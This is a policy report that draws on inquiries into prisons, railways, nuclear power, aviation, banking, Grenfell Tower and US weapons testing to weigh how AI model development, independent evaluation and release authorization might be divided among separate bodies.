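In 1993 the Prison Service of England and Wales became an executive agency of the Home Office. The home secretary remained responsible for policy, while a director general ran the prisons. Six prisoners in the highest security category escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994. On January 3, 1995, three more prisoners escaped from Parkhurst and stayed free for five days. According to *`Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape* (Ward, 1995), they had been gone for two and a half hours before staff worked out who was missing.

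The home secretary, Michael Howard, asked General Sir John Learmont to investigate, and presented the findings that October in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995). Learmont found that Parkhurst's staff had disregarded the service's own security manual and neglected the most basic precautions, and he traced many of the causes to the service's headquarters. His criticism extended to the Prisons Board, which managed the service, but no higher. Howard told the House of Commons that Learmont had not attributed the escape to any of Howard's policy decisions, and announced that the director general, Derek Lewis, had lost his post that day. Lewis had refused to resign, citing the board's unanimous confidence in his leadership.

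Jack Straw, speaking for the Labour opposition, called the distinction between policy and operations artificial and accused ministers of interfering every day. The service had sent ministers 1,000 documents in 83 working days, or about 12 a day. Straw understood that officials had called Lewis away from giving evidence to Learmont at least five times to advise ministers. Howard replied that he could not answer to Parliament for the prisons without asking what was happening in them. Many of the documents may only have kept ministers informed, so their number doesn't prove that ministers interfered.

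They also disagreed about the removal of Parkhurst's governor in January, which Howard had described as an operational decision. Straw asked whether Howard had let Lewis know that Lewis's job was at risk unless he suspended the governor. Howard did not answer the question. The Independent reported that Lewis accused Howard of political interference and of blurring the lines of responsibility.

The minister also did not receive some information that people in the service had. Straw said that, according to Learmont, sensors called geophones would have prevented the escape. In January Howard had told the Commons that geophones did not work during extensive building work, which was then under way at Parkhurst. But Wormwood Scrubs prison had kept its geophones running in similar conditions. Howard said in October that he had passed on what he understood at the time.

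One warning did reach Howard. The chief inspector of prisons, Judge Stephen Tumim, found such serious problems at Parkhurst that he wrote to the director general before leaving the prison and sent Howard a copy. Howard asked the director general for a full report, and said he received an assurance that the service had carried out all of Tumim's recommendations. The inspector had found the danger and reported it to the right person, but Howard relied on the prison service, which was the body under inspection, to tell him whether it had fixed the problem.

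Agency status is a doubtful explanation for the escape itself. The Independent's *Unfinished prison reform* describes overcrowding and industrial disputes in the 1980s and a serious riot at Strangeways prison in 1990, all before the service became an agency. *Political responsibility for UK prison security* (1998), an article in the journal *Public Administration*, reviews four serious security failures since 1983, ten years before the change. According to a letter in The Independent defending Lewis, the main problem was the gap between the leadership's intentions and what happened in practice, which would have existed inside a department too.

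Later events support this view. Learmont did not recommend ending the service's agency status, and it was still an agency in 2002. A minister told the House of Lords that escapes had fallen significantly after the inquiries led to better physical security and changed staff attitudes to it (Hansard, 1999). The service therefore became more secure without rejoining the Home Office. The split does help explain the dispute over blame, because both men could defend themselves by citing the same division between policy and operations. Lewis later sued and won full compensation, though the award does not show who caused the escape.

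An AI developer could similarly interfere with an evaluator by dictating the model version, the tools and the number of days for a test. The evaluator's report should therefore name whoever set each condition. Tumim's warning suggests that when a developer says it has fixed a flaw the evaluator found, the evaluator should also retest the model before the authorizer accepts that answer.

### The 2002 review of executive agencies

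Parkhurst belonged to one of Britain's many executive agencies. *Better government services* (2002), a government review, covers these agencies, which had grown in number to 127 and employed 57 percent of the home civil service. They ranged from a job-placement service with about 90,000 staff to a conference center with 50.

The review team concluded that the agency model had succeeded. Agencies had become more responsive to the people who used them, and since 1988 the civil service had shrunk by 16 percent while doing more and meeting higher standards. But it also found, as Dan's literature review noted, that agencies and departments had grown apart. Most of the people the team consulted thought the gulf between policy and delivery had widened, despite efforts to close it.

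These findings are compatible, because staff who concentrated on customers, as the reformers wanted, had less reason to keep up with ministers' plans. Departments contributed to the problem because few of their leaders had experience of running services. Some agencies mattered so little to their department's main aims that no senior official took an interest in them. The team thought this left their chief executives both too powerful and too exposed.

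The team reported that nobody in central government collected comparable data on how agencies performed. Its verdict of success and its account of the gulf are therefore largely judgments based on interviews, questionnaires and individual examples.

The review recommended that every agency have a senior sponsor in its department, at least one discussion a year with its minister and a "no surprises" rule that bound both sides. It also proposed replacing the regular review of each agency with reviews of everything that contributed to a particular result, from policy and legislation to daily operations. It did not propose returning the agencies' work to departments.

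Both ideas would suit AI evaluation. Under a no-surprises rule, a developer would have to tell the evaluator about any change to a model after testing, and the evaluator would have to report a serious danger at once, without waiting for the final report. A review of the whole process would follow one model from its training records to the decision to release it. This could expose a danger that each body had assumed another was testing for. Separate reviews of the developer and the evaluator would probably miss it.

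The review team also thought some services should not be agencies. It thought a department would often be better at running a service so politically sensitive that ministers want to know about daily decisions. For services that need independence from ministers, it preferred a body with its own board and aims set out in law. Prisons seem to be politically sensitive in this way, which may be why Howard and Lewis could not keep to their separate roles. An authorizer that blocked a major AI launch would attract at least as much ministerial attention, so it would need a statute to protect its independence.

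### Cave Creek

New Zealand's Department of Conservation was created by a split in 1987, when the government broke up the departments that managed public forests and land and gave the commercial work to state corporations and conservation to the new department. On April 28, 1995, 17 polytechnic students and one of the department's local managers crowded onto its viewing platform above Cave Creek, on the West Coast of the South Island. The platform fell about 30 meters and 14 people died, according to the Commission of Inquiry.

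The commission found that the platform collapsed mainly because of its design and construction (Engineering New Zealand, 2021). The department had made a series of mistakes in both and did not have the required building consent. After the collapse, it closed 106 other platforms for inspection, and 15 of them needed repairs (NZHistory).

People disagreed much more about who was responsible. The commissioner, Judge Noble, blamed a "systemic failure" in the department, caused largely by underfunding. In an epilogue on the Department of Conservation website, he wrote that everyone affected had been "let down by faults in the process of government departmental reforms." North & South's *Cave Creek* (2025) objects that this verdict in effect exonerated everyone, from the staff who put up the platform to the officials at head office, despite ample evidence of individual negligence. Three later reviews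 also failed to identify anyone responsible.

Nobody was prosecuted. The department's West Coast conservator, Bruce Watson, resigned as an act of personal contrition. The minister, Denis Marshall, gave up the conservation portfolio the following year but stayed in the cabinet. An inquiry by the State Services Commission cleared the department's head, Bill Mansfield.

Cave Creek is weak evidence against dividing public services. A shortage of money can lead people to improvise in any organization, and the old departments might have built an equally bad platform on the same budget. Noble criticized how the government had carried out the reforms, especially the resources it provided, more than the principle of separating conservation from commercial work. The same department planned, built and managed the platform. If it had applied for consent, someone outside the department could have questioned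 the design. In that respect, the case supports having a separate evaluator.

It also shows the limits of a check that the builder has to request. An evaluator cannot test an AI model it has never heard of, and a developer might start using a model inside the company without telling anyone outside. Someone would need to compare the models in use with a list of those that had passed evaluation. Otherwise, the authorizer might learn about a missing test only after an accident.

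### Schick's assessment and the Review of the Centre

The New Zealand reformers had promised to make it clear who was answerable for what. Mulgan, in *Public sector reform in New Zealand*, concludes that the reforms improved management more than accountability. Officials found it hard to specify in advance what departments should deliver, and people still held ministers responsible for matters that their agreements with departments didn't cover. *Getting Better* (2018) adds that reformers said a lot about accountability, meaning reports on agreed results, and very little about the harder idea of responsibility. A department could open all the walking tracks it had promised without anyone feeling responsible for checking whether a platform would hold 18 people.

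Writing a year after the collapse, Schick nonetheless judged the state sector more efficient, productive and responsive than before, and its services generally better. Schick drew on meetings with more than 100 politicians, managers and academics.

The officials Schick interviewed gave most of the credit to letting managers decide how to use their money and staff. Some attributed 75 percent or more of the improvement to this change. Schick contrasted this freedom with the contractual side of the reforms, which included separating policy advice from delivery. The officials were managers who had gained power and may have overrated its benefits. Even so, their impressions suggest that New Zealand's gains owed little to the splits, and that supporters of separate AI bodies should be careful about citing those gains.

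The contractual system required each of the 39 departments, however small, to negotiate annual agreements and report on its finances every month and on its agreed work every quarter. This could leave small departments with little capacity for policy advice. Some managers told Schick that such work had used up a substantial part of their organization's efficiency gains. A small AI evaluator could have the same trouble if it had to account for every test in detail to a developer, a ministry and an authorizer.

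Schick's most relevant criticism for AI is that each agreement had only two parties, such as a minister and a chief executive, though public work always affects a third. That third party might be the voters, the service's users or the government as a whole. Similarly, a developer and an evaluator could agree on tests that suited them both but left out a danger to people outside the negotiation. This is another reason for an authorizer or a standard-setter to decide what the tests must cover.

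A government advisory group returned to these problems in its 2001 *Review of the Centre*. It found the existing system a reasonable base but wanted to reduce fragmentation, coordinate services better and strengthen the shared culture of the public service. It mainly proposed new ways for agencies to work together, including networks of related agencies and temporary teams combining the knowledge of front-line staff with help from the center. Like the British team a year later, the group tried to improve how the separate bodies worked together and left most of the divisions in place.

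### The rails at Hatfield

Britain divided its railway much more thoroughly than its prisons. In 1994 the government transferred the track, signals and stations of state-owned British Rail to a new company, Railtrack, which it sold two years later. Contractors maintained the track, and other companies owned and operated the trains. A Rail Regulator enforced Railtrack's license, while the Health and Safety Executive was the main safety regulator.

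On October 17, 2000, a train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 185 kilometers an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* explains that repeated pressure from passing wheels had caused fatigue cracks in a rail, which broke into pieces. The official investigation blamed the contractor, Balfour Beatty, for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage the contractor.

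Railtrack was poorly placed to supervise its contractors. It had lost many of British Rail's engineers when the government sold the maintenance businesses, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). It paid contractors fixed prices under "closed book" contracts, so it had no clear idea what work it was paying for. It also had no register of the condition of its track and other assets. One of its quality managers, whose job description called for excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators that he knew nothing about railway engineering or railway safety.

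The company nevertheless had several warnings:

| Who knew | What they knew before the derailment |
|---|---|
| People responsible for the site | An inspection had found a fault 21 months earlier, and a replacement rail had lain beside the track for six months |
| Railtrack's head of track | Maintenance was poor and often fell short of the company's standards |
| The Rail Regulator | The number of broken rails had risen by 25 percent in three years |
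| Nobody | The condition of most kinds of asset across the whole network |

The details about the site come from the prosecution's case at a later trial, which The Independent reported. The prosecutor also said that a speed restriction would have prevented the derailment. David Ventry, the head of track, gave his warnings in 1999. Morse's *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation* quotes Ventry's view that the balance between commerce and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial", and a finding that Railtrack failed to act on his advice.

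The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), published six months before the derailment, shows that the regulator knew about the broken rails. Their number had risen from 750 in 1995–96 to 937 in 1998–99, and in August 1999 he told Railtrack to reduce it significantly. According to an answer in Hansard (2000), he later told the company that the excessive number was evidence of a breach of its license, and he and the safety authority commissioned an independent report.

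Information loss therefore explains only part of the failure. Without a national record, neither Railtrack nor the regulator could easily tell which places needed attention first. But the problems had largely been detected and reported, and were not acted on. People had found the fault at Hatfield and delivered a new rail, and Railtrack's own expert had told senior colleagues that maintenance was poor.

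Railtrack's incentives may have contributed. Its contracts with train operators gave it bonuses for reducing delays, which came to £25 million in 1998–99. Delays caused by its maintenance and renewal work had fallen by 26 percent since 1995–96, and the resulting cancellations had halved. Railtrack was improving on the measures that earned it bonuses while more of its rails were breaking. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when an employer rewards speed and cannot observe care. The regulator, lacking data on the condition of most assets, had concentrated on how much Railtrack spent.

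The National Audit Office recommended independent checks on the data that Railtrack supplied. The rail regulator planned to copy the water industry, where companies had to employ regulator-approved "reporters" to check their data. These reporters still worked for the companies they checked, so the plan would have kept some of the weakness of the audits in Gujarat.

### Other causes, and partial reunion

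Kemp puts much of the blame for Hatfield on the way the government divided the industry. British Rail's chairman had ultimately answered for the safety of the whole railway, and its departments shared a technical center that had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s. After the break-up, no single organization was responsible for how wheels and rails interacted. Commercial contracts also made it harder for engineers from different companies to meet and agree on a compromise.

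However, Kemp acknowledges that British Rail had never managed the interaction well and had not mentioned this kind of fatigue in its specifications for trains. He also points out that airlines, airports and air traffic controllers belong to many separate organizations and still achieve a high level of safety. Track replacement had been slowing for about 15 years before Hatfield, so the decline began under British Rail. Passenger traffic grew by 27 percent and freight by 35 percent in the first few years after the break-up, which put more strain on the rails. Morse gives an average of 750 broken rails a year for 1970 to 2010, so the number in 1995–96 was ordinary, but the later increase was unusual.

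The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, £3.5 million. He considered the contractor "two or three times" as culpable, according to The Independent's *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster*. The manslaughter charges against five managers failed. Separate legal duties helped the court establish what each company had done wrong, but it did so five years after the Hatfield derailment.

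Railtrack became insolvent in 2001, and Network Rail, which has no shareholders, took over the following year. It later brought maintenance in-house, though other companies continued to run the trains. Even after this partial reunion, a train derailed at Grayrigg, in Cumbria, in 2007 because of what the Judiciary of England and Wales (2012) describes as serious and multiple deficiencies in Network Rail's own inspection and maintenance. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that staff had missed an inspection and that investigators found the company did not fully understand the design and upkeep of its points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another.

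Broken rails became much rarer, averaging 150 a year from 2010 to 2020. Direct control of maintenance may have helped, but so may higher spending. Network Rail replaced and ground rails more intensively than either of its predecessors, and Kemp notes that this required heavy investment and a 200 percent increase in public subsidy. The figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from rejoining the functions and how much from paying for more work.

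In AI, an outside evaluator or authorizer would be in Railtrack's position, and the developer would be like the better-informed contractors. The outside body would have the equivalent of a closed-book contract if it received only a finished model and a short summary of the developer's own tests, with no right to see the records behind them. A developer could also repeat Railtrack's mistake by hiring outside testers and letting its own safety staff go, which would leave it with nobody able to understand a warning.

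After the derailment, Railtrack did not know which other rails were about to break, and its managers feared prosecution, so it imposed speed restrictions across much of the network and kept many of them for too long. The share of trains that ran on time fell from an average of 88 percent to 77 percent. An AI authorizer that learned of a dangerous flaw in one model, but could not tell which others shared it, might have to restrict them all.

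## Inquiries into industries that divide or combine building, testing and approval

In nuclear power, offshore drilling, aviation, banking and construction, investigators have asked who should check a risky product or company and who should approve it. This is closer to the AI question than the disputes over prisons and railways, which were mainly about who should run a service. After some disasters, investigators blamed an agency for combining too many jobs, and after others, a government for splitting one job among too many bodies. The US military has kept its weapons builders, testers and approvers apart for four decades. Auditors have studied that arrangement periodically, so the evidence on it does not come only from disasters.

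### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics came to believe that its wish to see reactors built was weakening its safety rules. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

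In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. It also found that the operators had made the same mistake as operators at a similar reactor in Ohio eighteen months earlier. After a valve stuck open in Ohio, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues about this mistake, and someone on the regulator's staff raised a similar concern, but neither the company nor the regulator warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

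The 1974 law removed a conflict of interest but could not make either body share what its staff knew. The old commission might have done no better, so the accident does not show that the split was a mistake.

### The Minerals Management Service

On April 20, 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an oil spill. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, enforced the rules on offshore drilling and also collected the government's oil and gas revenue from the companies it regulated. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), a month after the spill began, the department decided to split the agency. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Separate bodies took over leasing, safety enforcement and revenue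 collection.

There was plenty of evidence that the agency had been lenient. In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the law professor Peter Jan Honigsberg described how it had issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them. But a regulator may be lenient because it is short of staff, outmatched in expertise or under political pressure, whether or not it has a second mission. The national commission on the spill also mainly blamed the industry, finding that "failure of industry management" was the "clear root cause", as quoted in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), an account by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists.

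In *Structured to Fail*, Christopher Carrigan (2017) tested the idea that competing missions explain such failures. Data on a broad set of US federal agencies partly support it, since regulators with several purposes did perform worse. But Carrigan concluded from formal models and a detailed study of the Minerals Management Service that combining purposes can be better than dividing them, because the work may need close coordination even when the goals conflict. For example, officials who decide where companies may drill need to know how dangerous drilling there would be, and safety inspectors are the most likely to know.

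Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes proposals from before the spill that would have streamlined oil and gas management and potentially put all of it in one body instead of dividing it. Carrigan also observes that the disaster changed political attitudes only briefly. Even before BP capped the well, attention had returned to encouraging exploration to keep energy costs down. If politicians and voters wanted more drilling, a separate safety regulator would have faced much of the same pressure.

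Carrigan's argument weakens the case for splitting an agency to reduce leniency, but it concerns missions combined within a government. It would apply closely to an AI ministry that both promoted the country's developers and authorized their models. Letting a developer authorize its own models is harder to defend, because the developer earns money from launching them.

### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

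The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly, but under a program that Congress required, it delegates part of the certification work to manufacturers. Boeing, for example, pays the salaries of employees who act for the FAA as authorized representatives. The FAA, as evaluator and authorizer, is legally separate from the developer, but the developer employs much of the evaluation staff.

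The arrangement was meant to prevent information loss, because the engineers who design an aircraft know it best. Boeing's engineers did know of a danger on the 737 MAX, which had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. In a Boeing simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software acted wrongly, though federal guidelines were based on pilots reacting within four. Two crashes less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

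The House Transportation Committee's majority staff investigated. Business Jet Traveler reports that the law did not require Boeing to tell the FAA or its customers about the slow response, but that the committee called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable". In 2016 one authorized representative raised a concern inside the company but did not pass it to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The committee also found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of the system.

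According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Adding independent engineers would not have prevented this, because the managers had the final say.

Officials disagreed about how much needed to change. Good Morning America reports that the committee thought two crashes of an aircraft that met every rule proved the system "fundamentally flawed". Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA, said the system was not broken but could improve. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation and gave the FAA more control over the representatives.

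A future AI authorizer with too few experts may be tempted to deputize a developer's engineers in the same way. Those engineers would find more problems than outsiders would, but only if they had a duty to report directly to the authorizer and the developer could not punish them for reporting.

### Northern Rock

From 1997, three British authorities shared responsibility for financial stability. The Financial Services Authority supervised individual banks, the Bank of England monitored the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury controlled public money. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When lending in those markets fell sharply in August 2007, the bank could not replace its borrowing. In September, customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century.

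The House of Commons Treasury Committee found the following January that the supervisor had failed in its duty and that no one had clearly been in charge of the response. The Bank of England had given general warnings about banks' growing reliance on market funding, but it did not supervise Northern Rock. The supervisor had the power to intervene but did not use it enough. Poor supervision would have been a problem under a single authority too, but dividing responsibility probably made the response slower and less clear.

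The UK government abolished the Financial Services Authority in 2013. The remedy combined the supervision of banks' soundness with central banking, by moving it into the Bank of England, and separated it from the policing of how firms treat their customers, which went to a new authority.

### The Grenfell Tower Inquiry

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a high-rise in west London, and killed 72 people, 18 of them children. The public inquiry, chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. According to Cuffe, in *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*, the inquiry concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a very significant reason the tower had such dangerous cladding. It also strongly criticized bodies that had certified the products, such as the British Board of Agrément.

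As in Gujarat, these bodies depended on their clients, earning fees from the manufacturers whose products they assessed. They also relied on the manufacturers for information. Arconic, which made the tower's cladding panels, knew from its own tests that the panels performed very badly in fire when bent into the shape used there. It kept those results from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels.

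Several government departments and other public bodies shared the job of regulating construction. CIBSE Journal's *Inquiry calls for Building Safety Regulator with teeth* reports that the inquiry thought this arrangement had become "too complex and fragmented". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the inquiry thought a 2022 law had created new regulators without solving that problem. Fragmentation is only part of the explanation. Central government had been "well aware" of the risks before the fire. The local council also owned the tower while its own building inspectors approved the refurbishment, a conflict of interest that came from combining roles.

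The inquiry's main remedy was a single, independent construction regulator answerable to one minister. It would regulate products as well as test them, assess whether they met the rules and issue certificates. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification* describes the proposal as taking the whole process out of the commercial sector. The inquiry seems to have left room for private certificates, since it said only that it expected the regulator's to become "pre-eminent in the market". Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, so they could no longer show the certifier only the tests that went well. Each certificate would include every test result that supported it.

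In its official response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (February 2025), the UK government accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and the other nine, including the one for a single regulator, in principle. But it refused to let the regulator test products or issue certificates, because this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". It proposed to oversee the private assessors more strictly instead.

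The response does not explain the conflict at length, but one could arise in two ways. A regulator that had certified a type of insulation would have to admit its own mistake before banning it, and it would be policing private certifiers that competed with it. These are real drawbacks, and they match the theoretical case for having someone other than the original approver investigate an accident. The inquiry was worried about evaluators depending on manufacturers, while the government's concern was that an evaluator would have to judge its own work.

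The government's alternative may not remove the first problem. Under the proposals in the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), assessors would have to hold a license from the national regulator, follow a statutory code, and act transparently and independently of commercial interests. The regulator could oversee the whole process and punish bad assessors, though the threat of losing a license did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. None of the measures listed in the report would stop manufacturers from choosing and paying their assessors.

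More than nine years after the fire, Britain had not tried either version. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January 2026, as the basis for the planned single regulator, but the government had yet to introduce the main legislation and was still considering responses to its plans for product testing.

### How the US military divides the work

A military program office and the contractor it manages share the role of developer for a new weapon. Each service has its own agency that tests new weapons with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews the test plans, observes the tests and writes its own evaluation. A senior acquisition official, the authorizer, then decides whether full-rate production can begin.

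Congress created the test office in 1983 after reports that conflicts of interest among the people buying weapons had led to weak tests and poor equipment. The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter gives the director four important protections:

- Operational testing of a major program cannot start until the director has approved the plan, and the money for it, in writing.
- The contractor's employees cannot take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
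- Congress must receive the director's report in exactly the form in which the defense secretary received it.
- The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond limited production until Congress has that report.

The director cannot forbid production. The weapon's own program pays for the tests, but the director has to approve the funding, so the program can't avoid the tests by withholding money. Under the law, if the department puts a weapon into use before the final production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards, by which time troops may already have the weapon. Developers that use an AI model internally before anyone has authorized its release create a similar gap.

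All of these bodies belong to the Department of Defense, so the arrangement separates functions within one organization. The test office is more than an internal reviewer because it communicates directly with Congress.

### What the test office found, and what it cost

In *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 13 weapons. The test office had obtained more testing in eight cases and more realistic testing in nine. In five, it reached a different conclusion from the service's own testers, often a less favorable one.

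Some of the extra tests found serious faults. The test office made soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it, and some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and wiring. The Army redesigned the part. The Air Force wanted to postpone a mass parachute drop from the C-17 transport aircraft until after the production decision. The test office insisted on holding the drop before the decision, and testers found that turbulence from aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse. Army testers judged the M1A2 tank suitable for use, but the test office disagreed. The tank's turret moved without a command, and its machine gun sometimes fired by accident.

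The services' own testers mostly supported the test office, even when they disliked its demands. They told GAO it was easier to voice unpopular opinions when the office separately agreed with them. An outside evaluator may therefore improve insiders' reporting as well as produce its own reports.

GAO counted changes in testing but did not measure whether they saved lives or helped win battles. It also could not measure how many problems the services had fixed early because they expected the office to find them. There is therefore good evidence that separation improved detection and reporting, but nobody has quantified the benefit.

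The evidence that the department acted on the test office's findings is weaker. The department approved full production of the M1A2 although the office had found it unsuitable. It approved Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft, after the system had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria. It also approved the C-17 despite immature software and the failed airdrop tests. The reports still had some effect. The defense secretary required further tests of the M1A2, which the Army had called unnecessary, and the Army eventually corrected the safety faults.

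Program managers have long complained that the testers cause delays and ask for too much. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined this complaint across 454 programs that the test office oversaw between 2010 and 2014. Service officials identified significant disputes in 42 of them, or about 9 percent. GAO studied ten of the worst and found that the test office had raised valid concerns in all ten, and that only three involved considerable costs or delays.

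Two of those three show how much money or time can be at stake. The test office wanted the Navy to fire live missiles at an unmanned ship carrying a new destroyer's defenses, at an estimated cost of $320 million to $470 million. The office thought the Navy might recover about $230 million of that by reusing the equipment. It also wanted the Navy to set off explosives near the first of a new class of aircraft carriers, which would cause a delay of one to six months. The Navy preferred to wait for the second ship, five to seven years later, but it eventually tested the first ship in 2021, before that ship's first deployment.

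The test office estimated that the extra cost of operational testing averaged about 1 percent of total program cost across 78 programs. That is the office's own figure, but an independent assessment for the department in 2011 also found no significant evidence that testers typically drove up costs or caused delays. In the five years GAO studied, the office approved 620 test documents and rejected 14.

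A weapon takes years to develop and stays in service for decades, so a delay of a few months matters less than it would for an AI model that a competitor might overtake within months. Testing late also costs more, because the services may have to refit equipment they have already built. GAO has recommended bringing testers in earlier, but it warned in 1997 that putting them on program managers' teams could make them less independent. Assessors embedded at AI developers face the same trade-off between early involvement and independence.

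### The 2025 staff cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to give up every function that was redundant or not required by law. He said the office was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the change would save $300 million a year. The number of authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original 126 posts were filled.

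The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff told auditors they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank had matched a two-star general's when they argued with the services, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field.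 Some staff feared that the services would choose that route to avoid testing.

The auditors found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. They did not identify a weapon that had done so, but a year is too short to expect one. They also could not show that the cuts had made anyone safer by delivering good weapons sooner.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. In an August 2026 letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. They also wrote that Congress had demanded an analysis of the cuts and that the department had still not provided it.

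Hegseth said the cuts were for efficiency. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, had partly triggered the cuts. The law requires the president to tell Congress why he is removing a test director, but it did not stop the defense secretary from cutting most of the director's staff with a memorandum. Congress responded by requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. An AI evaluator housed in a government department would need legal protection for its budget and staff, as well as its director, from the start.

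### Where the chain broke

The three steps needed to stop a danger failed in different places.

| Case | Detection | Reporting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, after the 1974 split | The supplier's and regulator's staff recognized the operators' mistake | The warning did not reach the plant | None before the accident |
| Deepwater Horizon | Doubtful, as the regulator had waived many of its rules | – | The regulator issued the permits |
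| 737 MAX | Boeing staff saw slow pilot reactions and raised concerns | Boeing did not tell the FAA | No adequate change in design |
| Northern Rock | The Bank of England saw the general risk | It warned the industry publicly | The supervisor did too little |
| Grenfell Tower | The manufacturer had poor test results, and the government knew of the wider risk | The manufacturer hid its results | The government did not act in time |
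| US weapons | The test office often found faults that the services had missed or played down | The law sends its reports to Congress | Mixed: the department sometimes approved production first and fixed faults later |

In most of these cases somebody knew enough to be worried, but the knowledge either wasn't passed on or reached someone who did nothing. Inquiries make ignored warnings look more common than they are, because investigators search the files for them with hindsight, while a danger that nobody noticed leaves no record. The cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that AI legislators should spend more effort on reporting and action than on better tests. The weapons audits show that testing matters too, because there the separate evaluator made much of its difference by insisting on tests that the developer had not planned to run.

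The separate test office helps least with acting on its findings, a step it does not control. Its reports could force a public argument about the M1A2, but an official who wanted the tank could still approve it. The FAA could refuse Boeing approval but lacked information. An AI authorizer would need the test office's guaranteed reports, the FAA's veto, and managers willing to use that veto.

### Disagreements over the remedy

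After a disaster, Salazar split an agency to separate regulators from officials with an interest in the industry's growth. The US Congress of 1974 wanted the same separation. The Grenfell inquiry wanted to merge several agencies, but this conflicts less with Salazar's remedy than it seems to, because the inquiry wanted to join regulators to one another and to end the certifiers' dependence on the industry. Carrigan is the main dissenter on separating regulators from officials who promote the industry, and doubts that mixed missions explain as much as politicians assume.

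The sharper disagreement is over whether the evaluator should be part of the body that authorizes. The Grenfell inquiry wanted one public body to handle both testing and approval, so that commercial pressure could not influence the results and the regulator would know everything the tests had found. The British government wants to keep testing outside the regulator. US weapons law also separates the evaluator from the official who approves production, but its evaluator is a public office, while Britain's would be licensed private firms. US aviation law leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer, under the authorizer's supervision.

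None of the inquiries compared these arrangements with one another. Each investigated the arrangement that had failed and recommended a different one, without evidence of how the alternative would have performed in the same industry.

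## How AI evaluation and release decisions have worked in practice

By late 2026, AI developers and governments had tried several ways of dividing testing and release decisions, mostly through contracts and voluntary pledges. Developers that use outside evaluators usually still write the safety standard and decide whether to launch.

### Testing by invitation

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the company said its o3 model was tested by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and by private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the final candidates for launch. Results from an early checkpoint may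 not hold for the released product, because further training can change how a model behaves.

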